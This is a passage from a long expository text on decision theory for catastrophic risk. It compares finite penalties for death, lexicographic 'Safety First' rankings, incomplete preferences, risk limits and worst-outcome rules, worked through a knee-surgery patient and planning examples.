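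Comparing second numbers between lotteries with different risks is also meaningless. In the table, A's second number is 99 and B's is 9.91. If we add 100,000 times the first number to the second, A's becomes −901 and B's becomes −890.09, so B's is now higher. A and C have the same risk, so each one's second number falls by 1,000 and A's stays higher than C's.

Other comparisons stay the same under every permitted change. For example, one difference in risk can be twice as large as another. On the patient's original scale, where partial relief has utility 0.4, the step from partial relief to full recovery is 1.5 times the step from no change to partial relief. Each scale has meaningful units, but units of one can't be converted into units of the other. If we use the pairs (0, u′) for safe outcomes and (−1, 0) for o†, we can change only the zero and unit of u′.

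### Finite penalties that give the same order

For a finite menu of options, a finite penalty can produce exactly the same ranking. Rescale the safe utilities so that they lie between 0 and 1, and set u(o†) = −L. Let g be the smallest gap between two different risks on the menu. If [α, p] is safer than [β, q], the difference between their expected utilities is

αu′(p) − βu′(q) + (α − β)L.

The first term is at least 0. The second subtracts at most β, which is less than 1, and the third is at least gL. The safer lottery therefore ranks higher whenever L is at least 1/g. If two lotteries have the same risk, the penalty affects both equally and u′ determines their order. So any penalty larger than 1/g gives the same ranking as the two-number rule.

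For the three operations, the risks differ by 0.001, so any penalty above 1,000 is large enough. On the rescaled utilities of 1, 0.1 and 0.5, the order actually changes as follows:

| Size of the penalty L | Order |
|---|---|
| Below 395.9 | A, C, B |
| Between 395.9 and 890.9 | A, B, C |
| Above 890.9 | B, A, C |

The bound of 1/g is somewhat cautious because it allows for the worst possible combination of safe utilities.

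A penalty chosen for one menu may be too small for another. Suppose the surgeon adds operation D, which has a 0.8999% risk of death and otherwise leaves the knee unchanged. The two-number rule ranks D first, but with a penalty of 1,000, D is worth −8.999 and B about −8.901, so B still ranks higher. Because D's risk is one in a million below B's, the bound rises to one million. If the patient rounds every risk to the nearest one in a million, a penalty of one million is large enough for every menu she can describe.

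Without rounding, no finite penalty agrees with the two-number rule on all lotteries. For any penalty L, a lottery that gives death with a probability ε smaller than 1/(1 + L) and full recovery otherwise has expected utility 1 − ε − εL, which is above 0. The penalty rule therefore prefers this lottery to leaving the knee alone, while the two-number rule has the opposite preference.

No single-number score can represent the patient's ranking, even a nonlinear one. In *Decision Processes*, a review of the book that contained Hausner's theorem, Suppes (1955) mentions Gérard Debreu's observation in the same volume that no numerical function can represent the lexicographic order of the points in a plane. The same reasoning applies here. For each chance of safety α above 0, the patient prefers [α, x] to [α, z], so a score would have to leave an interval between the two. Intervals for different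 values of α could not overlap, because every lottery with the larger α must score higher. Each interval would therefore contain a different fraction, which is impossible because there are more values of α than fractions.

### A single number with an infinite part

Debreu's result applies to real numbers. Some larger number systems, such as the hyperreals, contain infinite numbers that obey the ordinary rules of arithmetic. Let I be a positive infinite hyperreal. Reversing the preferences in a corollary of Herzberg's theorem gives

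u([α, p]) = αu′(p) − (1 − α)I.

This infinite penalty, I, doesn't make all risks equal. An operation with a 99% chance of full recovery and a 1% chance of death is worth 0.99 − 0.01I, and one with a 1% chance of full recovery and a 99% chance of death is worth 0.01 − 0.99I. The first is worth 0.98 + 0.98I more.

Pedersen and Alexander (2025), in *Formal Power Series Representations in Probability and Expected Utility Theory*, extend this approach to a much wider class of preferences. They require a form of coherence modelled on Bruno de Finetti's, which roughly rules out any set of trades that leaves someone with a sure loss. Every complete and coherent set of preferences over a suitable collection of gambles then has an expected utility in some number system that contains the real numbers. They build these systems from power series in an infinitely small quantity. For the patient, with δ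 as that quantity, the series is

(α − 1) + αu′(p)δ.

The coefficients of the series are the same two numbers as before. We compare two series by the first coefficient that differs, which is lexicographic order again. The pair is easier to calculate with. Treating the series as a single number is useful mainly for showing that someone who gives safety absolute priority can still be maximising expected utility.

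### More than one unsafe outcome

The two-number theorem treats all unsafe outcomes as equally bad, so a patient who thinks a permanent coma is slightly better than death has to count the coma as safe.

One way to class both death and a coma as unsafe is to add a level. Herzberg's theorem allows a series of infinitely good outcomes, each infinitely better than the one before. Reversed to cover infinitely bad outcomes, it gives the patient three numbers to compare in order. The first is the chance of death with a minus sign, the second is the chance of a coma with a minus sign, and the third is the sum of the safe utilities weighted by their probabilities. She would now refuse to accept any chance of a coma in exchange for a better knee. But she would still choose a certain coma over a one-in-a-billion chance of death, because death has its own level, which comes first.

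She can avoid this by giving the coma and death the same first number and different second numbers. McCarthy and colleagues mention preferences of this kind in an argument against a version of continuity. Someone may prefer torture plus a dollar to torture alone, but prefer any chance of escaping the torture to the dollar. For the patient, death would be (−1, 0) and a coma (−1, k), with k above 0. An operation with a one-in-a-billion risk of death has a first number of −10⁻⁹, so it ranks above a certain coma.

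This ranking satisfies completeness, transitivity and independence because it has the form in Hausner's theorem. It violates Safety First as Shakerinava and colleagues state it, because they count any outcome better than o† as safe. But it satisfies a natural variant, in which any lottery with a chance of death or a coma is worse than every lottery with no chance of either.

The patient then has to find k. Suppose one operation brings full recovery with a 1% risk of death, and another brings partial relief with a 1% risk of a coma. Their second numbers are 0.99 and 0.396 + 0.01k, so the second operation is better if k is above 59.4. As with a finite penalty, she can find k from one pair of operations between which she is indifferent, but here the two operations are equally likely to end in catastrophe.

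## Checking which axioms must hold, and where

The patient can extend her utilities to lotteries that might kill her by using either a finite penalty for death or a separate scale for safety. Both methods require completeness, transitivity and independence for all lotteries, including the unsafe ones. The penalty also requires continuity for all lotteries, while the separate scale, as used in the two-number ranking of Shakerinava and colleagues, requires continuity only among safe lotteries but also requires Safety First.

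Few people have firm views on a 3% risk of death with one result against a 4% risk with another, so checking three axioms over every risky lottery looks hopeless. Fortunately, most of that work is unnecessary. The lemma behind the two-number theorem reduces every comparison of risky lotteries to Safety First or to the ranking of safe lotteries, and never assumes that the patient can already rank risky ones. If o† is the only unsafe outcome, it is therefore enough that

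- all four axioms hold among safe lotteries;
- Safety First holds;
- mixing two lotteries with the same chance of o† never changes their ranking.

These conditions produce the two-number ranking, which is complete and transitive and satisfies independence for all lotteries.

A similar shortcut works when the penalty is finite. If transitivity and independence hold for all lotteries, the patient can use the one indifference that fixed her penalty to convert any change in her risk of death into a change among safe lotteries, which she already knows how to rank. Completeness and continuity for risky lotteries then follow.

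### Why independence must cover risky lotteries

Independence among safe lotteries is not enough. Suppose the patient ranks safe lotteries by expected utility and puts every risky lottery below all of them. Between two risky lotteries, she prefers the one with the lower risk of death. If the risks are equal, she prefers the one whose worst safe outcome is better.

This ranking is complete and transitive, satisfies Safety First and agrees with all her safe preferences. She prefers the injection, which has a 90% chance of full recovery and a 10% chance of no change, to physiotherapy, which is certain to bring partial relief. Mixing each treatment with a 1% chance of death (o†) reverses her preference, because the worst safe outcome of physiotherapy is partial relief, while the worst safe outcome of the injection is no change.

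A more common pattern also violates independence. Suppose the patient refuses any risk of death when she can avoid it, but uses a finite penalty of −99 when every option carries some risk. She must choose between full recovery with a 1.1% risk of death and partial relief with a 1% risk. The first is worth 0.989 − 1.089 = −0.1 and the second 0.396 − 0.99 = −0.594, so she chooses full recovery. If we cancel the 1% risk that both options share, the choice is between full recovery with a 1-in-990 risk and partial relief for certain, and by Safety First she chooses partial relief.

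She places extra value on having no risk at all, like the captive who pays more to remove the last poisoned glass. Some decision theorists defend these preferences and reject the independence axiom, but neither the penalty nor the two-number ranking can represent such preferences.

### Where continuity fails

Under Safety First, continuity fails in many comparisons that don't involve certain death. In the previous section's example, operation B has a 0.9% risk of death and a poor result for the knee, while A and C both have a 1% risk and A has the better result. The two-number rule ranks them B, A, C from best to worst. Any mixture of B and C that gives B some probability has a risk below 1%, so it is better than A. C alone is worse than A, so no mixture of B and C is exactly as good as A.

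Continuity does hold among lotteries with the same risk of death, because the patient ranks those by their safe parts.

The method of keeping continuity on a familiar subdomain and extending the ranking from there also applies to problems other than catastrophes. In *Consequentialism, Non-Archimedean Probabilities, and Lexicographic Expected Utility*, Hammond assumes continuity only for decisions whose probabilities are ordinary real numbers, then extends the ranking to decisions with infinitesimal probabilities, which are positive but smaller than every positive real number. A further axiom requires that infinitesimal changes in probability can break ties but never reverse a strict preference. Together with independence, these axioms give a unique lexicographic extension. If death has a finite penalty, an infinitesimal risk of it matters only when everything else is equal, whereas under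 Safety First an ordinary risk of death matters more than everything else.

### The three places for death

Even without Safety First, the other axioms allow very few ways to place an outcome that is worse than all safe ones. If completeness, transitivity and independence hold for all lotteries, and continuity holds among safe lotteries, then Hausner's theorem assigns every lottery a list of numbers, and we can subtract one list from another entry by entry.

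Let s be the list for full recovery minus the list for no change, and let d be the list for no change minus the list for death. Both are positive, meaning that the first non-zero entry of each is positive.

Continuity puts the safe outcomes on a single line. Partial relief is exactly as good as a 40% chance of full recovery with no change otherwise, so it has the same list as that gamble and lies 0.4s above no change. In general, a safe lottery p lies u′(p)s above no change. All that remains is to compare d with the multiples of s:

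- If d = Ls for some number L, death lies on the safe scale at −L. This is the finite penalty.
- If d is greater than every multiple of s, death lies infinitely far below the safe scale. This is Safety First.
- Otherwise, some number L separates the multiples of s below d from those above it, but d is not equal to Ls. The difference between d and Ls is then smaller than every positive multiple of s. Death lies at −L, shifted up or down by an infinitesimal amount that only breaks ties.

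To tell these apart, we can ask the patient at what risk of death an operation that otherwise cures her would be exactly as good as physiotherapy.

| Place of death | Utility of a safe outcome o | Utility of o† | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the safe scale | u′(o) | −L | 0.6/(1 + L) |
| Infinitely far below | (0, u′(o)) | (−1, 0) | None, because physiotherapy is better at any risk |
| On the scale, with a tie-breaker | (u′(o), 0) | (−L, −1) or (−L, 1) | None, but her preference switches at 0.6/(1 + L) |

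Suppose L = 999, so the switch comes at a risk of 6 in 10,000. If o† has utility (−999, −1), an operation with that risk has utility (0.4, −0.0006) and physiotherapy has utility (0.4, 0). She prefers physiotherapy, but any reduction in the risk makes the operation better. If o† instead has utility (−999, 1), she breaks the tie in favour of the operation because it is more dangerous. The axioms allow this preference, though it is hard to see why anyone would want it.

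Accepting some risk of death therefore rules out Safety First but doesn't quite establish continuity. The gap doesn't matter in practice, because a choice could reveal the tie-breaker only if the patient knew the risk exactly, which she can't. So she can use a finite penalty and settle exact ties however she likes.

### Several levels of catastrophe

Suppose the patient would not accept any chance of a permanent coma for the sake of her knee. Shakerinava and colleagues would still count the coma as safe, so continuity fails among the lotteries they call safe.

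The lemma still holds, because its proof doesn't use continuity. Death keeps its own first number, but the safe lotteries need a list of k numbers instead of one, and the full utility becomes

u([α, p]) = (α − 1, αu′₁(p), …, αu′ₖ(p)).

Continuity among safe lotteries is needed only to keep the second part of the utility to a single number. Without it, if there are n outcomes, the n − 1 safe ones need at most n − 2 levels. Death adds one more, which gives the limit of n − 1 that Blume and colleagues derived.

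The patient may not want avoiding death to take priority over avoiding a coma. We can find out by asking the patient what chance of death, with a safe outcome otherwise, would be about as bad as a certain coma.

| Answer | Death | Coma | Safe outcome o |
|---|---|---|---|
| None is small enough | (−1, 0, 0) | (0, −1, 0) | (0, 0, u′(o)) |
| About 1 in 5 | (−5, 0) | (−1, 0) | (0, u′(o)) |
| Only certain death is as bad | (−1, 0) | (−1, k) | (0, u′(o)) |

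The previous section described the rankings in the top and bottom rows, but the middle row is often the most natural. A reservoir planner who minimises expected deaths, and uses cost only to break ties, treats a flood that kills five people as five times as bad as one that kills one person. The planner trades floods against each other at a finite rate but never accepts more expected deaths to save money. Continuity therefore holds among lotteries over floods, except for ties, and a version of Safety First puts expected deaths before cost.

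With more outcomes, we can use the same question for each pair of neighbouring catastrophes. Independence has to hold across all the levels, since otherwise we couldn't infer anything about one pair of lotteries from the patient's answer about another.

### Infinitely many outcomes

Two numbers are still enough to rank lotteries when there are infinitely many safe outcomes, as long as the four axioms hold among lotteries over those outcomes. One linear utility then covers all the safe outcomes.

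But if continuity fails among safe lotteries, there may be no finite list. McCarthy and colleagues showed in 2017 that the levels can be ordered in any way. For example, there can be another level between any two, as with fractions. The ranking still works because McCarthy and colleagues restrict the lists so that any two different ones have a first entry where they differ.

Infinitely many outcomes can also force the choice between a penalty and Safety First. Suppose a planner faces an endless series of possible floods with utilities −1, −2, −3 and so on, and considers a dam collapse worse than all of them. A proposed design is worth 10 if the dam holds but has a one-in-a-million chance of collapse, while a safe alternative is worth 0.

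If we replace the collapse with a flood whose utility is −20 million, the proposed design is worth about 10 − 20 = −10, which is worse than the safe design. A collapse is worse than that flood, so by independence the original proposal is worse still. The same argument works for any benefit and any positive probability of collapse, because there is always a bad enough flood. Safety First therefore follows, even though the planner assumed only that a collapse is worse than each flood. A finite penalty for the unsafe outcome thus requires safe utilities to have a lower bound.

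### What the patient can conclude before placing death

The patient may not be able to answer any of these questions about death. Von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves found it "very dubious" whether the completeness axiom was an appropriate idealisation, as McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021) recall in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*.

Her safe preferences already settle some comparisons between risky lotteries. Set the utility of no change, her worst safe outcome, at 0. Then [α, p] is at least as good as [β, q], wherever death lies below the safe outcomes, exactly when

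α ≥ β and αu′(p) ≥ βu′(q).

The condition on αu′ is necessary because death might be only slightly worse than no change, and the condition on α because death might be enormously worse. If both hold, every penalty in between gives the same answer, and so does Safety First.

These are the two numbers the lexicographic ranking uses, but here one lottery ranks at least as high as another only if it does at least as well on both. Operation A is better than C wherever death falls in the patient's ranking of outcomes, because their risks are equal and A has the better result. B is safer than A but has a worse result, so the patient can't rank them until she knows more about her attitude to death.

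The 2017 paper by McCarthy and colleagues contains a general result of this kind. Any incomplete ranking that satisfies transitivity and independence consists of exactly the preferences shared by all its complete extensions that satisfy independence. So the patient can fill the gaps in her ranking without violating independence, and she doesn't have to pretend it is already complete.

If she also accepts Safety First, she can use the lemma to rank any two lotteries with different risks of death, even if she can't rank all safe lotteries. Only pairs with the same risk can remain unranked.

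### Sets of utilities

Suppose instead that she accepts a finite penalty but can only say that it lies between −199 and −1,999. We can represent her preferences with a set of utility functions, one for each possible penalty, and rank one lottery at least as high as another only when its expected utility is at least as high under every function in the set. *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, 2001) proves that such a set exists for suitable incomplete preferences over lotteries.

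Physiotherapy is worth 0.4, so an operation that otherwise cures her is better than physiotherapy under every penalty if its risk of death is below 3 in 10,000, and worse under every penalty if the risk is above 3 in 1,000. She can't rank operations with risks in between against physiotherapy.

Being unable to rank two options is different from being indifferent between them. If she were indifferent between physiotherapy and an operation with a risk of 10 in 10,000, reducing the risk to 9 in 10,000 would make her prefer the operation. Here she still cannot rank them after the reduction, because the operation is better under some penalties in her range and worse under others.

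Aumann's earlier paper, *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962), developed a counterpart of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory that uses a single utility function. The function gives p a higher utility than q whenever the person strictly prefers p, but a higher utility doesn't imply a preference, since unranked lotteries also receive utilities. For the patient, a penalty of −1,000 would give such a function, but it wouldn't show which comparisons she had left open. In a correction with the same title, Aumann (1964) reported that one of the original theorems was false as stated. It holds if a finite number of linear functions define the preferences, or under a stronger continuity assumption.

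Neither approach accommodates Safety First. Aumann's continuity condition, which McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas describe in the 2021 paper, is weaker than the usual ones. It requires that if every mixture of p and q that includes some p is better than r, then r is not better than q. The Safety First ranking of the three operations violates even this condition, because every mixture of B and C that includes some B is better than A, but A is better than C. Representing preferences by a set of real-valued utilities requires a stronger condition, mixture continuity, under which q would have to be at least as good as r. Someone who puts safety first therefore can't satisfy either continuity condition by giving up completeness.

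### Gaps and continuity conflict

Even without Safety First, a patient with gaps in her preferences has to give up some form of continuity. If an operation has a risk of exactly 3 in 10,000, a penalty of −1,999 makes it and physiotherapy equally good, and every other penalty in her range makes the operation better.

If she counts the operation as strictly better at the limit, any increase in risk removes her preference. This violates the Archimedean condition, which requires a strict preference to remain when a small enough chance of anything else is added. If she leaves the pair unranked, the operation is better at every lower risk but not at the limit, which violates mixture continuity. She can't call the two equally good either, because physiotherapy would then be better at any higher risk, and she leaves those pairs unranked.

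(The set of utilities above counts the operation as strictly better even though one function in the set gives a tie. Evren (2012) characterised the preferences for which a compact set of utilities can respect every strict preference.)

The conflict is general. McCarthy and Mikkola, in *Continuity and completeness of strongly independent preorders*, show that if a ranking satisfies transitivity and independence and contains at least one strict preference, it must be complete whenever mixture continuity and a slightly strengthened Archimedean condition both hold. Galaabaatar, Khan and Uyanık (2018), in *Completeness and Transitivity of Preferences on Mixture Sets*, show that the same conclusion follows without independence and with a weaker form of transitivity.

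In 2017, McCarthy and colleagues took this as a reason to distrust the intuitions behind continuity, because many writers find the case for allowing gaps stronger. This gives the two-number ranking some indirect support. But a patient can have gaps without thinking that death is infinitely bad, and giving up one form of continuity doesn't commit her to Safety First.

### Coherent preferences

Pedersen and Alexander avoid the conflict by assuming neither completeness nor continuity. They start from whatever preferences a person has and require only that these be coherent.

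Their theory concerns gambles that pay amounts of utility in different states of the world, on a scale fixed in advance. Weakly preferring f to g commits a person to swapping g for f. Someone's preferences are incoherent if we can choose a finite number of these swaps, at any positive stakes, so that

- the person ends up with no more utility in any state; and
- at least one swap was a strict preference, or the overall result is a clear loss.

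What counts as a clear loss can vary. De Finetti's original requirement concerned losses of at least some fixed amount in every state.

For example, let gamble H pay 1 if a coin lands heads and cost 1 if it lands tails, and let gamble T do the reverse. Suppose someone strictly prefers H to nothing and considers T at least as good as nothing. If they accept both, they gain 1 and lose 1 however the coin lands. Their preferences are incoherent because they consider one swap a strict improvement and the other no worse, yet the two together leave them where they started.

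Being indifferent between H, T and nothing is coherent, and is what we would expect with a fair coin. It is also coherent to prefer H to nothing and have no view about T, but any coherent completion of those preferences must rank T below nothing.

Pedersen and Alexander prove that any coherent set of preferences extends to a complete and coherent one. The original preferences don't have to be transitive, in that someone may prefer f to g and g to h without having compared f with h. The extension supplies the missing preference. The extension may need a utility scale with infinitesimals, since the theorem doesn't require continuity.

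The patient can look for the same kind of mistake, although she is comparing lotteries rather than gambles over states. Suppose she prefers an operation with a 1-in-1,000 risk of death to physiotherapy, yet prefers physiotherapy to a coin toss between the two. The toss differs from physiotherapy only when it gives her the operation, which she prefers. No complete ranking that satisfies independence can include both preferences, so she has to revise one of them before extending the rest.

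Coherence guarantees that an extension exists, but the patient still has to choose one.

### A checklist

1. Test the four axioms among safe lotteries. If completeness fails, use a set of utilities for the safe outcomes. If continuity fails, use a list of numbers.
2. Take several pairs of lotteries, safe and risky, and add the same chance of o† to both members of each pair. If this reverses a considered preference, neither extension fits.
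3. Check whether the safe utilities have a lower bound. If they have none and o† is worse than every safe outcome, Safety First follows and step 4 is unnecessary.
4. Find the chance of o† that makes the best safe outcome exactly as good as the worst one for certain. A positive number determines the penalty. If the worst safe outcome is better at every positive chance, use two numbers.
5. If there is more than one unsafe outcome, ask what chance of the worse one would be about as bad as the milder one for certain, and add a level only if no chance is small enough.
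6. If step 4 gives only a range of penalties, compare the options at both ends of the range. If it gives no answer at all, rank one lottery above another only when it does at least as well on both α and αu′(p) and better on one of them, with the worst safe outcome at 0.

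## Rival rules: risk limits, the worst case and weight on rare events

The patient fails the second step of the checklist if she prefers physiotherapy when it is completely safe but prefers the operation once both treatments carry the same extra risk of death. If she keeps both preferences after thinking them over, neither a penalty nor a separate scale fits them, and she needs a rule that gives up more than continuity.

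### Roy's safety-first rule

In 1952 the economist A. D. Roy proposed that investors should minimise the probability that their wealth falls below some disaster level d. (Roy called this "safety first", but it is a different condition from the Safety First axiom.) An investor who knows only the mean m and standard deviation σ of a portfolio can't calculate that probability. If m is above d, however, Chebyshev's inequality gives an upper bound of

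σ²/(m − d)².

The bound is lowest for the portfolio with the highest (m − d)/σ. If d is $50,000, a portfolio with a mean of $110,000 and a standard deviation of $15,000 has a ratio of 4, so its chance of disaster is at most 6.25%. A second portfolio, with a mean of $140,000 and a standard deviation of $30,000, has a ratio of 3 and a bound of about 11%. Roy's investor therefore chooses the first and gives up $30,000 of expected wealth.

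For someone who does know the probabilities, minimising the chance of disaster satisfies all four axioms, because it maximises expected utility with a utility of −1 for disaster and 0 for everything else. But the rule treats all safe outcomes as equally good. It ranks physiotherapy and doing nothing equally for the patient, since neither can kill her. If she breaks such ties with her safe utilities, she gets the two-number ranking.

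### Maximising under a risk limit

A risk limit reverses these priorities. With a limit of t, the patient chooses the lottery [α, p] that maximises

αu′(p), subject to 1 − α < t.

The quantity αu′(p) is the expected utility when death is assigned 0, the same utility as no change to the knee. The risk limit is meant to account for whatever else is bad about death. Any option that violates the limit ranks below every option that meets it.

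This rule violates independence. Suppose the limit is 1%, and the patient compares physiotherapy with an operation that brings full recovery but has a 1.5% risk of death. The operation breaks the limit, so she prefers physiotherapy. Now suppose that she gets her chosen treatment only if a coin lands heads, and no treatment if it lands tails. Choosing the operation now carries a 0.75% risk of death, which is within the limit. It has a value of 0.5 × 0.985 = 0.4925, compared with 0.2 for choosing physiotherapy, so she now prefers the operation.

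She could even get around her own limit by drawing lots, with a 60% chance of the operation and a 40% chance of physiotherapy. Her risk would then be 0.9% and the value would be 0.6 × 0.985 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.751, so the rule ranks the draw above physiotherapy. But if the draw selects the operation, she faces a 1.5% risk again, and under the rule she must refuse it.

Continuity fails as well. An operation that offers full recovery with a 0.99% risk of death is worth 0.9901, far more than physiotherapy at 0.4. At a 1% risk, the same operation ranks below doing nothing, and no risk in between makes it exactly as good as physiotherapy.

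### The limit, the penalty and the separate scale compared

Suppose the patient has four options:

| Option | Risk of death | u′ of the safe part | αu′(p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physiotherapy | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Keyhole operation | 0.2% | 0.7 | 0.699 |
| Open operation | 0.9% | 0.95 | 0.941 |
| Knee replacement | 1.5% | 1 | 0.985 |

The three rules each put a different option first:

| Rule | Order, from best to worst |
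|---|---|
| Risk limit of 1% | Open operation, keyhole, physiotherapy (knee replacement breaks the limit) |
| Penalty, u(o†) = −100 | Keyhole operation (0.499), physiotherapy (0.4), open (0.041), knee replacement (−0.515) |
| Separate scale for safety | Physiotherapy, keyhole, open, knee replacement |

With the risk limit, the patient accepts a risk four and a half times that of the keyhole operation for a gain of 0.25 in her knee. She acts as if death were no worse than a bad knee until the risk reaches the limit, and then as if it were infinitely bad. With a finite penalty, she requires the same improvement in her knee for each unit of added risk, however high the risk already is. She chooses the knee replacement if the penalty is below about 7, the open operation if it is between 7 and 35, the keyhole operation if it is between 35 and 149, and physiotherapy if it is higher.

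A limit is easy to state and check, and she can use one without deciding how bad death is, but she still has to choose the limit. Arzac (1974), in *Utility Analysis of Chance-Constrained Portfolio Selection*, observes that supporters of risk limits admit the choice may depend on how much expected wealth a looser limit would bring. An investor who chooses the limit this way is already trading risk against wealth.

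Harry Markowitz had shown what form that trade must take. If an investor ranks portfolios only by expected wealth E(W) and the probability F(s) of ending below a survival level s, and accepts the axioms of expected utility, the investor must maximise

E(W) + cF(s)

for some constant c, which Arzac takes to be negative. This is a finite penalty of size |c| for ruin. So a risk limit can serve as a first step. The investor finds the best portfolio at every possible limit, then uses the penalty to choose among them.

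Some of the portfolios found in the first step are never the right choice in the second. In Arzac's example, three mixtures of two risky assets are each the best available at some limit:

| Portfolio | Probability of ruin | Expected wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Half in each asset | 0.35 | 0.89 |
| Two thirds in the first asset | 0.55 | 0.97 |
| All in the first asset | 0.75 | 1.12 |

An investor with a limit of 0.6 chooses the portfolio in the middle row. But a coin toss between the other two has the same 0.55 probability of ruin and a higher expected wealth, 1.005, so at least one of them beats the middle portfolio whatever the penalty. The last portfolio is best if the penalty is below 0.575, and the first is best if it is above that. This problem doesn't arise if the assets' returns follow a joint normal distribution and their means are above the survival level.

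### Limits for several bad outcomes

Ekenberg, Boman and Linnerooth-Bayer (1997), in *Catastrophic Risk Evaluation*, propose adding risk limits to expected utility. In their simplest version, an option is undesirable if it has an outcome with a value below one threshold (such as 0.10) and a probability above another (such as 0.15).

Limiting the risk of each bad outcome separately can allow a combined risk above the limit. An operation with a 0.6% risk of death and a 0.6% risk of permanent coma meets a 1% limit on each, although the chance of one or the other is 1.2%. Ekenberg and colleagues therefore add up the probabilities of all the outcomes below the value threshold. They also allow stricter limits for worse outcomes.

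The method also works when the decision-maker has only ranges for the numbers. In one example, a company rejects any strategy with an outcome that could have a value below 0.45 and a probability above 0.65. The managers put the value of one outcome between 0.40 and 0.60 and its probability between 0.20 and 0.70, so they reject the strategy. The strategy would pass if the lower end of the value range were 0.05 higher, so the managers know to check that estimate first.

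Ekenberg and colleagues acknowledge that sometimes every option breaks the limit and one still has to choose. The patient then needs some way to trade off the size of a risk against everything else, which a limit had let her avoid.

### Concern for the worst outcome

Economists developed another family of rules to explain Allais's results. Essid (1997), in *Choix dans le risque et effet de certitude*, describes Allais's choices as follows. Most people prefer 1 million francs for certain to a gamble that gives 5 million with probability 0.1, 1 million with probability 0.89 and nothing with probability 0.01. But they also prefer a 0.1 chance of 5 million to a 0.11 chance of 1 million. No assignment of utilities fits both preferences.

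Only one option in the first choice guarantees a million, while both options in the second can leave a person with nothing. Gilboa, in *A Combination of Expected Utility and Maxmin Decision Criteria* (1988), and Jean-Yves Jaffray, in *Choice under risk and the security factor* (1988), independently proposed that people care about what a lottery guarantees, its security level, as well as its expected utility. The security level is the worst outcome that has a positive probability. In Gilboa's model, the value of a lottery is an increasing function of its expected utility and the utility of its worst outcome.

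Jaffray's formula, as Essid reports it, is

V(p) = a(c₀) Σ pᵢ[u(cᵢ) − u(c₀)] + v(c₀),

where c₀ is the worst outcome of p and pᵢ is the probability of outcome cᵢ. The term v(c₀) is the value of the guarantee. The sum measures how much better than the guarantee the lottery is on average, and the positive number a(c₀) determines how much that counts.

Completeness and transitivity hold for all lotteries in these models, but the other axioms are weaker. In Essid's version:

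- Independence holds when p and q have the same worst outcome. Mixing both with any third lottery, in the same proportion, then leaves their ranking unchanged.
- If p is at least as good as p′ and q at least as good as q′, a mixture of p and q is at least as good as the same mixture of p′ and q′, provided that p and q share a worst outcome and so do p′ and q′.
- Continuity holds for three lotteries when the best and the worst of them share a worst outcome.
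- A lottery becomes better if the chance of getting at least c rises for some outcome c and falls for none.

This fits Allais's choices if, for example, winning nothing has a utility of 0, 1 million has a utility of 1, 5 million has a utility of 1.3, and any lottery that can result in nothing loses 0.1. The certain million is then worth 1, and the gamble is worth 0.13 + 0.89 − 0.1 = 0.92. In the second choice both options lose 0.1, so the 0.1 chance of 5 million is still better, at 0.03 compared with 0.01 for the 0.11 chance of 1 million.

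### A fixed charge for any chance of death

The patient can use the same idea for death alone. She ranks safe lotteries by expected utility as before, so the guarantee matters only when death is possible. In the simplest version of Jaffray's formula, every lottery with a positive risk of death then has the value

V([α, p]) = αu′(p) − (1 − α)L − K.

Here L is an ordinary finite penalty, and K is a fixed charge for any chance of death, whatever its size.

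Suppose L is 99 and K is 0.1. As the risk shrinks to zero, the value of an operation rises towards u′(p) − 0.1, not u′(p). The patient therefore accepts no risk of death for a gain of 0.1 or less. For the gain of 0.6 from physiotherapy to full recovery, she accepts a risk of up to 0.5%. Without the charge K, she would accept up to 0.6%.

The fixed charge allows a person to accept a small risk of death to escape poverty but not to recover a day sooner. Independence rules out this pair of preferences. Stefánsson's distance rule also allows it, but that rule counts steps between outcomes, while the fixed charge uses the person's own utilities.

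The patient now places extra value on having no risk of death at all, so any option that carries some risk takes a penalty. With the same numbers, an operation that brings full recovery with a 0.55% risk of death is worth 0.35, so she prefers physiotherapy at 0.4. If we add a 1% chance of death to both options, both take the penalty. The operation is then worth about −0.64 and physiotherapy about −0.69, so she prefers the operation. This is the same reversal that made her fail the checklist.

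If K is 1 or more, it exceeds the whole range of her safe utilities, so no improvement can make up for it and the Safety First axiom holds. But when two lotteries are both risky, K applies to both, so she still compares them with a finite penalty of 99. She ranks the three operations from earlier A, C, B, while the two-number rule puts B first. In the extreme case that Essid mentions, lotteries are ranked first by their worst outcome, and expected utility only breaks ties. A 1% risk of death and a 99% risk have the same worst outcome, so expected utility decides between them. A pure maximin rule, which considers only the worst outcome, would rank them equally.

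### Problems with the worst-case models

A fixed penalty for any risk of death makes going from no risk to a one-in-a-billion risk worse than going from one in a billion to one in a million. That may be reasonable for someone who values the guarantee itself, but it is hard to defend by appealing to the badness of death, since the second increase adds about a thousand times as much risk of death.

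It also makes the ranking depend on whether a risk is exactly zero, which nobody can establish by observation. Zimper (2007), in *Strategic games with security and potential level players*, notes that preferences of this kind require discontinuous utility representations. If the patient learns that physiotherapy has a one-in-a-trillion risk of a fatal blood clot, its value falls by the full K. K is then subtracted from all her options and no longer affects the choice.

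According to *Security and Potential Level Preferences with Thresholds* (2007), experiments suggest that people systematically violate these models when a bad or good outcome is unlikely. The paper adds a threshold to how people perceive the worst outcome, so a very unlikely death wouldn't trigger the penalty. This fits the data better, but it removes the special concern for tiny chances of catastrophe that made the models attractive here.

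Michèle Cohen extended the idea in 1992 to the best outcome, or potential level. *Quantile Maximization* classes Cohen's security level with rules based on the worst outcome and the potential level with rules based on the best. In Cohen's model, independence holds only among lotteries that have the same security and potential levels. The patient could therefore add a fixed bonus for any chance of a perfect knee and a fixed penalty for any chance of death. If the bonus is larger than the penalty, she will accept some chance of death for a tiny chance of a perfect knee.

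When there are infinitely many outcomes, a lottery may have no worst one, as in the endless series of floods. Essid then says that two lotteries have the same security level if they are guaranteed to do at least as well as exactly the same outcomes. Essid's axioms imply that utility is bounded among lotteries with the same security level, so this approach doesn't allow unlimited penalties either.

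### Chichilnisky's axioms

Chichilnisky's proposal starts from a different complaint about expected utility, that it neglects rare events. In this approach a lottery assigns an outcome to each possible state of the world, such as each possible temperature of the planet, and each state or range of states has a probability. Chichilnisky calls a ranking insensitive to rare events if, for any two lotteries x and y, there is some ε above zero such that

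x ≻ y if and only if x′ ≻ y′,

whenever x′ and y′ differ from x and y only in an event with a probability below ε. We may change the outcomes in that event as much as we like.

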